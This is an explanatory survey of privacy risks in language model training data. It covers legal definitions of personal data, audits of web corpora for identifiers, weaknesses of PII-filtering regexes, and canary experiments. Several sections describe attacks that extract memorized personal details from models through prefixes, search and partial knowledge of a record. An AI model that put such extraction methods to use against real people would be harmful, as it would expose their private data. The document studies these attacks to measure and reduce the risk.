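# Privacy of language model training data and the evaluation of privacy-preserving NLP

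## Why training on collected text raises a privacy problem

A language model is a program that estimates which words are likely to come next in a text. Chatbots, translation systems and phone autocomplete run on such models. Developers train them on very large collections of text, much of it copied from the web, that contain the names, addresses, illnesses and quarrels of people who have never heard of the developer. A finished model can reproduce some of that text, and researchers in natural language processing (NLP, the computer methods for handling human language) try to measure how much. Privacy-preserving NLP is the branch of the field that looks for ways to use text, or train models on it, without exposing the people it is about.

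Language models are trained on collections of text too large for anyone to read beforehand. According to *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022), Google's 2018 model BERT was trained on 16 gigabytes of text and OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 on 570 gigabytes. A gigabyte of plain text is roughly a thousand books. Programs gather much of this material by downloading news sites, blogs and social media pages in bulk. The campaign group Privacy International objects, in *Large language models and data protection* (2024), that the people who wrote this material neither knew it would be used this way nor agreed to it.

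### How a model comes to memorize

Training goes as follows. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes a run of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could follow. The training program looks up which token does follow in the collected text, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) so that this token would have received a slightly higher probability. It repeats the step across the whole collection. For a passage of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the quantity that training pushes down is

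$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the token that really comes next.

A language model improves its predictions mostly by learning general patterns, such as grammar, spelling, common facts and the usual shape of a letter. But the training objective does not distinguish these patterns from one woman's telephone number. No rule of language predicts the digits that follow "you can reach her on", so training can raise their probability only by storing those particular digits in the parameters. This is memorization, a model's retention of specific training text beyond the general patterns of language. Brown and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that a model may have to memorize some examples to do as well as possible on data with many rare cases, and language has many. They add that models are especially prone to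 memorize atypical passages, which are also the most likely to contain private information.

A person can extract a memorized passage from a language model by supplying a prefix, meaning a text for the model to continue, which the model then continues with the original words. Google's *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* (2020) gives an example from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. After a prefix that begins "East Stroudsburg Stroudsburg", GPT-2 produces a long block of text containing a particular person's full name, telephone number, email address and physical address. This example shows that recovery is possible, but not how often it happens. Larger models memorize more, and so do models whose training text repeats a passage many times, according to the survey by Smith, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2023), *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models*.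 Some passages come out only when the prefix includes a long stretch of the original, so a tester who tries only short prefixes will miss them.

Leaks of text from a user's current prompt are a different problem, since that text need never have been part of the training data.

### What counts as identifying a person

Personally identifiable information (PII) is information that singles out a person, alone or in combination with other information. *The Conundrum of Trustworthy Research on Attacking Personally Identifiable Information Removal Techniques* (Ochs and Habernal, 2026) uses the usual division into direct and indirect identifiers. A direct identifier, such as an email address, is enough by itself. An indirect identifier, such as a birth date, postcode or occupation, works only in combination with others. Many people share a birth date, but few of them live in the same postcode, and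 perhaps only one of those is a dentist. Free text also contains clues that have no column in a database, such as the author's writing style or the events in a story, and these can identify the author too.

European law uses the term "personal data", which Ochs and Habernal treat as a synonym for PII, but the legal definition is wider. Article 4 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A diagnosis alone does not identify anyone, but it is personal data if it relates to an identifiable patient. The article lists some identifiers, such as a name, an identification number and location data, but it also includes factors specific to a person's physical, genetic, mental, economic, cultural or social identity, so no list could cover all personal data.

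Whether a person is identifiable depends partly on who has the data. The European Data Protection Board, the body of EU data protection regulators, takes this position in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted in July for public consultation. The guidelines count people as identifiable if someone can tell them apart from others, by means reasonably likely to be used, in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. In one example, a hospital sends extracts from patient records to an independent research institute. The extracts alone do not allow identification. The hospital can still tell whose they are, but whether they are personal data for the institute depends on what the institute could find out. The guidelines apply a stricter test to a press release because its readers include investigative journalists, who are better at identifying people than the average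 reader.

The definition itself has been in dispute. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment to narrow it. White reported in October 2026, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the member states had rejected the change. The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position at that time.

American law on medical records works from a list. Under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a hospital or insurer may treat a record as de-identified, and so outside the privacy rule, once it has removed 18 kinds of identifier. This is the "Safe Harbor" method. The rule's text in the government's continuously updated online code, the eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, lists them:

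- names, places smaller than a state, and dates more exact than a year (together with ages over 89);
- telephone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and internet protocol addresses;
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers, and the serial numbers of vehicles and devices;
- fingerprints and other biometric identifiers, and full-face photographs;
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code.

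Some entries are detailed. For instance, the first three digits of a postcode may stay if the area they cover has more than 20,000 inhabitants.

The last of the 18 entries on the list is a catch-all for other unique identifying characteristics, and the hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient. Guidance from HHS, the US health department, gives the occupation "current President of State University" as an example of such a characteristic. It also explains that the rule covers a doctor's free-text notes as well as the fields of a form, though the rule is harder to apply to notes. HHS allows a stand-alone "Newark, NJ" to stay in a patient's intake notes, because nobody can tell whether it is the patient's home or the scene of a car accident. Instead of using the list, a hospital can have a qualified expert certify that the risk of identification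 is very small. HHS acknowledges that both methods leave a very small risk. It prepared the guidance with the help of a workshop in 2010, long before anyone could ask a language model to identify the patient in a record.

The difference between the two laws is large for people who write software. A program can search a document for telephone numbers and email addresses, but it has no comparable way to search for any information relating to an identifiable person. The strictest reading of the European standard may be impossible to meet while keeping a text worth reading. Ochs and Habernal cite a 2022 study of court documents by Weitzenboeck and colleagues, in which redaction that would defeat an adversary holding the originals left the text useless. Courts have to keep their originals, so such an adversary always exists. The EDPB's reading eases this problem somewhat, because a redacted text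 may be anonymous for a recipient with no realistic way to get the originals, even though it is not anonymous for the court.

### Privacy depends on who tells whom

Under both laws, the test is whether information points to a person. Brown and colleagues think this test misses most of what people mean by privacy. In their main example, Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob replies by asking about custody of her children, and later tells Charlie the news. No message needs to contain a number or an address. Whether anyone has wronged Alice depends on whether Bob was free to pass the news on, which may not be clear from the messages.

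Contextual integrity, a framework from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, describes a flow of information by five features: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the terms on which the information is shared, such as in confidence or under a legal duty. Changing any one of these may change people's expectations. A crisis counsellor may tell the emergency services what a texter has said if someone is in danger, but otherwise may tell almost nobody. Training a public chatbot on a person's messages keeps the subject and type of information the same but makes anyone who uses the chatbot a potential recipient.

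Deleting listed details falls short of this standard for several reasons. People write even secrets with a standard format in unusual ways, such as an email address spelled out as "first initial last name at gmail dot com". Other secrets have no format. Bob's question about custody reveals the divorce without mentioning it, so a tool that looks for fixed categories will miss it. Sensitivity also changes over time. Some 300 journalists kept the Panama Papers, leaked files on offshore companies, secret for a year before the files became front-page news, but the identity of the sources has to stay secret more or less permanently.

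Differential privacy protects single records by setting a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the output of a computation. It covers every record whatever the content, so nobody has to decide what is sensitive, but somebody must decide what counts as a record. If a record is one sentence, a secret repeated in the next sentence is still exposed, and even if a record is everything a person ever wrote, the secret may also appear in other people's messages. Brown and colleagues found an example in the Enron emails, a collection of the failed energy company's internal mail that is widely used in research. An employee had sent a colleague his wife's Social Security number to arrange insurance. She did not work there and had written nothing in the collection, so withholding her own text would not have protected her. The guarantee also weakens as more people's records contain the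 same secret, even though a secret shared among 300 journalists is no less a secret than one shared between two friends. Brown and colleagues do not dispute the mathematics, and they accept that a model trained with this protection is better than the same model without it, but they object to developers presenting it to users as a promise about privacy.

Part of this argument is out of date. In 2022, the tools for finding sensitive text were mostly taggers that sorted words into preset categories, and Brown and colleagues doubted that software could connect a question about custody with a divorce. Current language models make such inferences easily, which Ochs and Habernal consider a new danger because attackers can use the same ability. The rest of the argument holds up better, since if the text doesn't include the terms on which Alice confided in Bob, a more capable model won't find them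 there either.

Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that its authors explicitly intended for fully public use, now and in the future. Some publicly accessible web text does not qualify because someone leaked it, published another person's details out of malice, or got a privacy setting wrong. Authors also delete text, but a model trained on the earlier version retains it. They argue that asking for consent would not solve the problem because one person cannot consent on another's behalf. They make one exception, for a user who adapts a publicly trained model to private messages and is the only person who ever runs the result.

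The main objection to training only on text meant for the public is practical. Brown and colleagues report that a model's error falls as a power law in the size of the training collection, so visible improvement takes roughly a tenfold increase. They also admit that separating text meant for the public from the rest "remains challenging". Web pages carry no label stating what their authors intended. By the same power law, losing half the text should do rather little harm, while losing 99 per cent should do a good deal, but Brown and colleagues don't estimate how much the rule would exclude. The rule is also hard to reconcile in principle with their argument that privacy is a matter of degree and setting, because it relies on a yes-or-no category. In one of their own examples, a developer posted a name, address and telephone number on the code-sharing site GitHub as contact details. That person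 did mean the public to see them, though hardly as the output of a chatbot. The rule works best as a statement of what a full guarantee would require, and is unfinished as a method for collecting text.

### Two aims, and the attacks that test them

Privacy-preserving NLP has two aims that people often confuse. The first is to protect a text before its release, as when a court publishes rulings or a hospital shares notes with researchers. This usually involves PII removal, which means deleting, masking or replacing the identifying details. The second is to protect the people in a model's training data from those who later use the model.

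Suppose a hospital holds 1,000 discharge letters, one of which begins: "Maria Lund, 47, harbour pilot in Karsund, came in on 3 March after a seizure." The hospital removes names, towns and dates before releasing the letters. A tester acting as an attacker then searches the web for harbour pilots aged 47, tries similar searches for every other letter, and correctly names 60 patients, or 6 per cent. Now suppose the hospital instead keeps the letters private and trains a model on the originals. The tester types "Maria Lund, 47, harbour pilot in Karsund, came in on 3 March after", checks whether the model supplies the seizure, and repeats this for each letter. The attack succeeds for 15 letters, or 1.5 per cent. The first attack reveals who the patients were and the second reveals what was wrong with them, but both tests judge the protection by counting successful attacks.

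Neither percentage means much without a threat model, a statement of what an attacker knows, can access and wants. The attacker on the released letters had a search engine. If the attacker also had a local newspaper report about a pilot who collapsed at work, the 60 percent might rise to 70. The attacker on the model already knew each patient's name, age, job and date of admission, which is plausible for a colleague but much less so for a stranger. Smith and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where the attacker can only submit text and look at the output or its probabilities, from white-box access, where the attacker also knows something of the model's inner workings, such as its parameters. Anyone who downloads a publicly released model has its parameters. Some attackers would not need a letter's contents, because learning that a letter about Maria Lund was in the training data is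 enough to show that she had been a patient.

Counts of this kind can understate or overstate the risk. A failed attack shows only that the protection worked against that attacker, and Brown and colleagues warn that attacks improve over time, so today's figures understate the risk. A successful attack may not be the result of a leak. If a fifth of the letters concern seizures, a model that had never processed Maria Lund's letter would still guess the topic of some letters correctly. Ochs and Habernal suspect a similar flaw in the published attacks on PII removal, where the attacking model may have memorized the original documents before the test.

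## What personal information the training text contains

The most direct way to find out what personal information a model has been exposed to is to search its training corpus, the text it was trained on. For most current models this is impossible because developers keep the corpus to themselves, as Subramani, Ghate and Diab note in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026). Researchers therefore search published corpora instead. A search cannot show whether a model retained a given address or would ever reveal it.

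### Counting identifiers in public corpora

*Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora* (Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues, 2023) searched two datasets in full for personal information. C4 consists of 365 million English web pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of the web. The Pile combines 22 smaller collections, including research papers, patents and film subtitles, into 211 million documents. The paper used two kinds of detector. One was a set of regular expressions, which are patterns that describe strings of characters, such as "three digits, a hyphen, four digits". The other was Presidio, a Microsoft tool that combines such patterns with a model trained to recognise names.

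Raw counts from these detectors mean little, because many hits are wrong. The team drew 200 random hits from C4 for each type of identifier and each detector, and checked all 2,800 by hand. They did this themselves because hiring outsiders would have exposed people's personal information again. Multiplying a detector's raw count by its precision, the share of hits that are correct, gives an estimate of how many real identifiers it found.

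Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, did the same for ten corpora with their own regular expressions, checking about 100 hits per type in each. mC4-en, another web corpus, had the largest totals, with an estimated 201 million email addresses and 4 billion phone numbers. In 2026 Subramani, Ghate and Diab searched the Pile again with stricter patterns and checked 1,750 hits, some from their own detectors and some from Elazar and colleagues' detectors. The table gives the estimates for C4 and the Pile, with precision in brackets.

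| Corpus and study | Email addresses | Phone numbers | IP addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4, Subramani and colleagues (2023), Presidio | 9.0 million (99%) | 18.7 million (96%) | 0.5 million (26%) |
| C4, Subramani and colleagues (2023), patterns | 6.5 million (75%) | 15.1 million (68%) | 0.5 million (39%) |
| C4, Elazar and colleagues | 7.6 million (99%) | 19.7 million (92%) | 0.8 million (56%) |
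| The Pile, Elazar and colleagues | 19.8 million (43%) | 38 million (65%) | 4 million (48%) |
| The Pile, Subramani, Ghate and Diab | 12.6 million (77%) | 0.3 million (22%) | 4.4 million (57%) |

For C4 the three estimates are fairly close. For the Pile, the two estimates of phone numbers differ by a factor of more than a hundred, and the choice of pattern does not fully explain the gap. Elazar and colleagues judged 65 per cent of their phone hits in the Pile to be real, while Subramani, Ghate and Diab checked hits from the same detector and judged almost none to be real. Many ten-digit strings look like American phone numbers, including 2147483647, a common programming constant that begins with the area code for Dallas. The way Subramani, Ghate and Diab drew their sample may also matter. It covered five kinds of source, and if each contributed equally, hits from academic papers counted for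 as much as hits from web pages, where real phone numbers are probably more common. I would not rely on either figure without a larger check.

All these estimates omit identifiers that the detectors missed. Counting those would require reading whole documents and marking every identifier, which none of the three teams did.

The totals also don't show how unevenly the hits are spread. About 98 per cent of the C4 pages with any hits had six or fewer. Subramani and colleagues read the 100 pages with the most, which had between 999 and 6,888 each. Thirty-one were lists of mobile phone numbers with the owners' full names, eight were American voter files with home addresses, and five were logs of bank transactions. Many of the others were false alarms, such as lists of book numbers. They also found a list of dead Americans' Social Security numbers, although every Social Security hit in their random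 samples had been false. A random sample can easily miss numbers concentrated on a few pages, and finding no real ones among 200 hits is compatible with up to about 1.5 per cent being real, which would be some 35,000 of Presidio's 2.4 million hits.

### Illnesses, convictions and résumés

Disclosing a person's diagnosis can do more harm than disclosing their email address. Japanese law gives extra protection to medical history, disability, criminal record and similar facts about an identifiable person. Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara (2026), in *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models*, looked for such facts in 2.61 million Japanese texts from Common Crawl. A name detector found names in 1.06 million of them. Two small language models then screened those texts, and both flagged the same 2,373. A larger model, with some correction by hand,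 confirmed 1,216, of which 377 concerned medical history and 316 disability. Another 65 concerned sexual orientation or gender identity, which the law does not list. Two people checked the 954 texts on health, disability and crime, and on average found 90 per cent of the labels correct.

The search found protected information in about one text in 2,100, but the true share is probably higher. The researchers wanted clean examples for training a classifier, so they threw out doubtful cases. These included 72,262 texts that one of the small models had flagged by itself. The researchers checked 100 of them and found that 11 were flagged correctly. If that rate held for the rest, about 8,000 of them contained protected information. The search also skipped people whom a text identifies without naming them.

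Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed audit of a web collection in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*. They examined CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion captioned web images that also comes from Common Crawl. They ran Presidio on a random 0.1 per cent of the set, or 12.8 million image-caption pairs, covering the captions and any text that software could read in the images. Many hits were false, so they inspected flagged items by eye before counting them. They found credit cards, passports, driving licences and a child's birth certificate.

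A keyword search for résumés produced 3,770 images, of which 805 showed a legible résumé or cover letter that was not obviously fake. For 168 of these, the team found an online profile or news report that matched on at least three details, such as employer and graduation year. Scaled up, this gives an estimated 136,000 to 200,000 résumés of traceable people in the full set, at 95 per cent confidence. The estimate is a lower bound, since the keyword search missed some résumés and many real people have no public profile. Some résumés listed a disability or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

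CommonPool's builders had tried to protect people by blurring their faces, but by the audit's estimate the software missed at least 100 million faces. Taking a picture down also gave only partial protection, because the captions stayed in the dataset even for the 21.4 per cent of image links that no longer worked by April 2025.

### How corpus builders filter

*Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical filter, used to build the three-trillion-token corpus of the same name. A program uses three regular expressions to search every document for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. If it finds five or fewer matches, it replaces each with a placeholder that names the type. If it finds more, it deletes the document. It deletes Reddit posts at the first match because they are so short. The corpus also excludes any code file in which a further tool finds a password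 or access key.

Masking affected 0.02 per cent of Dolma's documents and deletion 0.001 per cent. Those shares are surprisingly small, given that Elazar and colleagues' estimate for C4 comes to one email address for every 48 pages. Dolma's other filters may have already removed most pages containing personal information, or the patterns may have missed a lot of it. Soldaini and colleagues also found that models performed equally well whether they used masking or deletion, which is expected when so little text changes.

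Other builders make different choices about what to remove:

- ROOTS, the multilingual corpus behind the BLOOM model, has rules for email addresses, IP addresses, social media handles and long identifying numbers, according to Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues (2023), in *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus*. Piktus and colleagues (2023), in *The ROOTS Search Tool*, report that the script ran on one large web component before training. They used an improved version to hide personal details in their public search tool, so the first script had evidently left some behind.
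- *GlotCC* (2024), a corpus for minority languages, replaces email and IP addresses but leaves phone numbers alone, because patterns for them produce too many false alarms.
- FineWeb-2, a web corpus in more than 1,000 languages, masks email addresses and public IP addresses. Names and phone numbers may remain, as *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on a model trained on part of it, acknowledges.
- *The German Commons* (2025) adds Presidio to its patterns and also removes bank account and credit card numbers. Names are not on its list.

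A worked example shows what such filters do. The builders of another multilingual corpus printed their patterns in *mOSCAR* (2024). The one for email addresses is

`^[\w\.]+@[\w-]+\.[\w-]{2,4}$`

It requires some letters, digits, underscores or dots, then an @ sign, then a name without dots, then one dot, then two to four characters and nothing more. The pattern for phone numbers accepts almost any run of 5 to 24 digits, with a few optional hyphens, dots or spaces between them. Suppose a web page contains this invented post, and a program tests each item in it separately:

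> Maria Lund, 47, harbour pilot, had a seizure at work on 14-03-2024. Write to mlund@karsund.no or ring 212-555-0144.

The program removes the email address and the phone number. It also removes the date, which fits the phone pattern. This is left:

> Maria Lund, 47, harbour pilot, had a seizure at work on (removed). Write to (removed) or ring (removed).

The patterns remove her contact details, but a reader can still learn who she is and what happened to her. Her contact details would have remained too if they had been written slightly differently. The email pattern misses addresses that are spelled out in words and any address ending in ".co.uk", because of the second dot. The phone pattern only matches numbers that start with a digit or a plus sign, so it misses "(212) 555-0144", a very common American format. The passport pattern matches any 6 to 15 capital letters or digits, so it would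 delete the word "LONDON" from a headline.

Better patterns would fix most of these errors, but linking the seizure to Maria Lund requires software that can connect a name with a fact that may be several paragraphs away. Minamoto and colleagues trained classifiers to do this, and their best one scored above 95 per cent on held-out parts of its training set. Just under half of the texts it then flagged in the wider corpus contained protected information. Nearly all the rest discussed illness, crime or disability without revealing such details about an identifiable person.

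Speed is the other obstacle. Minamoto and colleagues estimate that the classifier would need more than a month on eight graphics processors to process the full corpus of 184 million texts, while a cruder one could finish within a day on eight ordinary processor cores. Soldaini and colleagues rejected even Presidio as too slow for Dolma. Dolma's successor, Dolma 3, uses a language model as a filter, but only on some parts, such as PDF documents. Researchers use much smaller collections to test how well removal tools perform when computing time is not a constraint.

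### Conversations with chatbots

Developers also train models on what people type into chatbots. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King and colleagues at Stanford compared the privacy policies of six American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to use customers' chats for training by default, and some kept them indefinitely. They wrote "appear" because the policies often left out essential details. A policy also describes what a company allows itself to do, which may be more than it actually does.

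*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, September 2026) draws on leaked internal documents and real prompts to describe how OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT conversations, sometimes in full. The contractors rate and criticise the chatbot's replies, and OpenAI uses their work to improve its models, for instance to make them flatter users less. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), Europe's top court ruled in 2025 that the company that collects the data is responsible for informing users.

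The contractors do not see usernames. OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information before they read anything, but it conceded that sensitive details can get through. This is unsurprising, since the filters for web text also miss personal information. People use ChatGPT as a therapist or a friend, and the details they give can identify them without a username.

Outsiders can occasionally check data collected from users. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) is a public dataset built from usage records of a program that extracts information from web pages. The program sent these records to its makers unless users switched this off, and nobody asked users to agree to publication. A scan found people's names in 43.3 per cent of the rows, and email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses in 4 to 6 per cent each. Most were bylines and business contacts from public pages, and the builders left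 them in. The large developers' chat logs are probably far more intimate, but outsiders cannot scan them because they are not public.

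## Experiments that plant secrets in the training data

Prompting a trained model can show that it outputs a particular string, but not why. A model that outputs someone's phone number may have memorized it from one page or from fifty copies, or may have produced it by chance. Researchers can distinguish these cases by adding an invented secret, called a canary, to the training text a known number of times and then testing the model.

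### Canaries and exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, set out the method. The tester writes a sentence with a gap, such as "The door code at Karsund hospital is ...", and fills the gap with six random digits, say 418302. After training a model on text that includes this sentence, the tester computes the probability that the model gives to the sentence with each of the million possible codes, and sorts the codes from most to least probable. The planted code's position in that list is its rank. Its exposure is

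$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2(\text{rank}),$$

where $|R|$ is the number of strings that could have filled the gap.

For six digits, $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000$ is about 19.9. If 418302 has rank 1, the second term is zero and the exposure is 19.9 bits, the maximum. At rank 1,000 the exposure is about 10 bits. A code that nobody planted would on average land halfway down the list, which gives an exposure of about 1 bit. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses needed by an attacker who tries the codes in the model's order. Such an attacker finds a code at rank 1,000 on the thousandth try, while blind guessing takes 500,000 tries on average.

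The raw probability of the planted sentence is a poor measure of memorization, because it depends mostly on how ordinary the sentence is. Any decent model of English gives "Mary had a little lamb" a higher probability than "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training text. Ranking the planted sentence against strings of the same form removes this effect.

An ordinary user may not find a secret even when its exposure is high. In one test the planted sentence was "The random number is 281265017", and the model ranked it first out of a billion possibilities. But the most probable first digit was 0, so a user who typed the opening words and always accepted the top suggestion would have missed it. Carlini and colleagues therefore wrote a search program that keeps many partial strings and always extends the most probable one. It found a fully memorized nine-digit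 number with about 100,000 queries instead of a billion.

Ranking every possible value of a longer secret is impractical. Checking all sixteen-digit card numbers would have taken one graphics processor 4,100 years. Testers instead sample some of the alternatives and fit a curve to their probabilities, so the estimated exposure can exceed the theoretical maximum. In tests with a theoretical maximum of 30, the search program always recovered the canary when the estimate was above 33 and never when it was below 31.

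### The early results

The 2018 experiments used recurrent networks, an older design than current language models use. The first model had about 600,000 parameters and trained on 5 megabytes of financial news, plus one sentence containing a social security number. When a prompt gave the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits, the model supplied the rest. A small English-Vietnamese translation model fully memorized a similar canary that was inserted four times in its training data.

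The largest test was on Smart Compose, the Google feature that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. Its model trained on billions of word sequences from users' messages. The canaries were runs of five or seven random words, and the attacker knew the first two and last two. A canary that occurred once in a billion sequences left no measurable trace. One inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10, which Carlini and colleagues judged far too low for their search program to succeed. That judgement is safe for the seven-word canaries, which have three unknown words. If the vocabulary has 30,000 words, an exposure of 10 still leaves the attacker about 26 billion candidates to try, but it would leave only about 30 for a five-word canary, which has one unknown word.

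Carlini and colleagues also tested whether memorization comes from training for too long. On a small sample of the news text, exposure stopped rising once the model was at its best at predicting unfamiliar text, even though training continued. Three standard remedies for overlong training (weight decay, dropout and storing the parameters less precisely) did not prevent extraction of the canaries. Differential privacy did, and testers now also use canaries to check its guarantees.

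"The Secret Sharer" also tested whether real secrets can be extracted as planted ones can, using separate models trained on the mail of individual Enron employees who had sent credit card or social security numbers. The extraction program recovered three of the ten numbers. Each model was trained on only a few megabytes of one person's mail, so the result is weak evidence about secrets in a web-sized corpus.

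### Repetition, corpus size and timing

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, planted text in much larger models during pretraining, the initial training on general text. Their eight main models cover every combination of size (1 or 8 billion parameters), corpus (100 or 500 billion tokens of web text) and condition (with or without planted text). The planted texts included invented biographies with nine details each, such as a birthday, an email address and a long random identifier. The team randomly assigned each text to be inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They first deleted 7,540 web documents that matched a planted text, so the copy counts would be accurate.

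More copies led to more memorization, and the larger model needed fewer copies to memorize a secret than the smaller one did. On nearly every test, memorization rose more slowly with the number of copies when the corpus was five times larger. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend diluting sensitive data by training on more text. Dilution should help a person whose details are on one page, if the number of copies stays fixed as it did in the experiment. But a developer who collects five times as much web text also collects more copies of some pages and the details of many more people.

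Timing also mattered. In six further models with 1 billion parameters, the planted texts appeared during only part of the training. The model that received them only in the first quarter showed no memorization of them by the end, while the one that received them only in the last quarter memorized more than a model that received them throughout. Wei and colleagues therefore advise developers to put sensitive text early in training. This is hard to do with customers' conversations, because developers often use them for fine-tuning, a shorter stage that comes after pretraining.

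Some experiments on fine-tuning use invented people. For *PANORAMA*, Selvam and Ghosh (2025) had a language model write 384,789 texts about 9,674 fictitious people, including forum posts, reviews and small ads. They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on a subset of the texts, with 1, 5, 10 or 25 copies of each. Given the start of a text, the model produced a close match to the rest in 8.8 per cent of cases with one copy, 35.2 per cent with 5, 40.0 per cent with 10 and 51.2 per cent with 25. The rate rose from 4 to 68 per cent for small ads, but only from 12 to 28 per cent for social media posts.

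The general trend is believable, but the differences between types of text may be mostly noise. Every percentage for a single type is a multiple of four, which suggests the test used about 25 texts of each. Selvam and Ghosh also copied the whole training set rather than selected texts, so the model with 25 copies trained for 25 times as long. A close match means most of the wording overlaps, which can happen even if the phone number is wrong.

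### How one person's data affects another's

In these experiments, each planted text counts as a separate case. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, tested whether one person's data changes the risk to others. They took real email addresses from the Enron collection and checked that GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, did not already produce them. They then inserted each address once into Wikipedia passages and fine-tuned the model on the result. After training, they prompted the model with 25,000 short snippets of web text and searched the output for the planted addresses.

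Some addresses did not appear in a test soon after the model trained on them, but appeared after it trained on other text. Such cases made up as much as a third of the memorization. The trigger was usually a similar name in the later text. For example, training on one John's address could make the model output another John's. Borkar and colleagues confirmed this by deleting passages with overlapping names from the later text and repeating that stage of training, after which only 10 of the 177 late-appearing addresses still appeared. This qualifies the advice to put sensitive text early in training, because a secret that does not appear in a test halfway through may still appear later.

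Adding people had a similar effect. The team trained ten models on between 10 and 100 per cent of the addresses. The model trained on half of them revealed 57, and the model trained on all of them revealed 283. Every model's training data included the same first tenth of the addresses. The model trained on all the addresses revealed more than seven times as many from this tenth as the model trained on the tenth alone. These figures come from tests that sampled each word partly at random. The total rose less steeply in tests that always used the most probable word.

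Removing some people's addresses from the training data also exposed other people's. The team deleted every address that the model had revealed, trained a new model from the same starting point, and repeated the test with the same prefixes. The new model revealed addresses that the first had not, and it took four rounds before no new ones appeared. Chance differences between training runs do not explain this, because five models retrained on the unchanged data revealed fewer new addresses.

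The addresses that surfaced after a removal already had unusually high probabilities in the original model, so an attacker with other prefixes might have obtained them anyway. This makes the result less alarming, though still awkward for a developer who honours deletion requests. The person whose data the developer deleted is still better off. The people most misled are those who took their address's absence from the first test as a sign of safety.

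### What the attacker already knows

An attacker who knows most of a record can recover the rest far more easily than one who knows only a name. When the smaller corpus contained 16 copies of a biography, attacks on the larger Hubble model were almost always right if the attacker knew most of the other details, but much less accurate if the attacker knew only the name. In the easiest version, the attacker had the whole biography except one detail and chose that detail from a list. Accuracy also depended on the kind of detail, and a model could memorize one fact from a biography but not another.

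In an experiment with planted chat logs, the model could hardly pick out the right description of a person from ten candidates when given their username. When given the description and asked to pick the username, it was right 34 per cent of the time for chats with 64 copies in the training data, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Testing in only one direction can therefore miss a leak.

In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (May 2026), Furukawa and Oprea examined a case closer to commercial practice. They took medical and legal questions from Reddit, assigned each to an invented person, and extended the conversations with tasks that call for personal details, such as drafting an email to a doctor. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on these conversations. Their attacker can see the model's token probabilities but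 not its parameters. The attack searches widely for complete answers and, for cities and birth dates, lowers the scores of answers that the model would give for anyone.

The table shows how often the right answer was among the attacker's 50 best guesses in the medical data, before and after fine-tuning.

| What the attacker has besides the name | City, before | City, after | Birth date, before | Birth date, after |
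|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.1% | 15.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Age, sex, race and similar facts | 12.4% | 20.9% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| A few keywords about the symptoms | 12.2% | 19.8% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| A short summary of the symptoms | 12.1% | 20.0% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| The usual format of the conversations | 7.6% | 22.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| The conversation without its identifiers | 8.0% | 22.6% | 0.0% | 2.6% |

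The "before" columns matter because the original model had no data on the invented people and still produced many of their cities correctly, even after Furukawa and Oprea excluded New York and Los Angeles, which it produced for almost everyone. For cities, an attacker who knew the format and filled it with a made-up complaint did about as well as one with the real conversation. Imitating the training text apparently helped more than knowing the patient's symptoms. For birth dates, the real conversation helped, but the success rate was still very low.

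Email addresses were easier to recover than birth dates. When the attacker knew only the name, 15.9 per cent of addresses were among the 50 guesses, up from 7.9 per cent before fine-tuning. With any of the other kinds of knowledge, the figure was about 21 per cent. With only five guesses, fine-tuning raised the success rate of the name-only attack from 2.5 to 4.6 per cent. Fine-tuning helped the attacker more with larger models. When the attacker had a summary and five guesses, it added 13.8 percentage points to the success rate for a model with 14 billion parameters, 4.8 for one with 7 billion, and nothing for one with 3 billion.

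Repetition had no consistent effect here. The invented people appeared in fewer than three conversations each on average, and none appeared in ten or more, so the result doesn't contradict the experiments with dozens of copies. But it suggests that counting copies is a poor way to predict which customers are at risk in a small dataset.

Furukawa and Oprea also tried removing the identifiers before training, with the same Presidio tool that researchers use on web corpora. It caught every email address but missed more than a third of the locations, and most of what it masked as dates was something else, such as a dose of medicine. The model trained on the masked conversations wrote masks in 36 per cent of its medical replies that needed personal details, even when the user had supplied those details.

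### How far the results carry over

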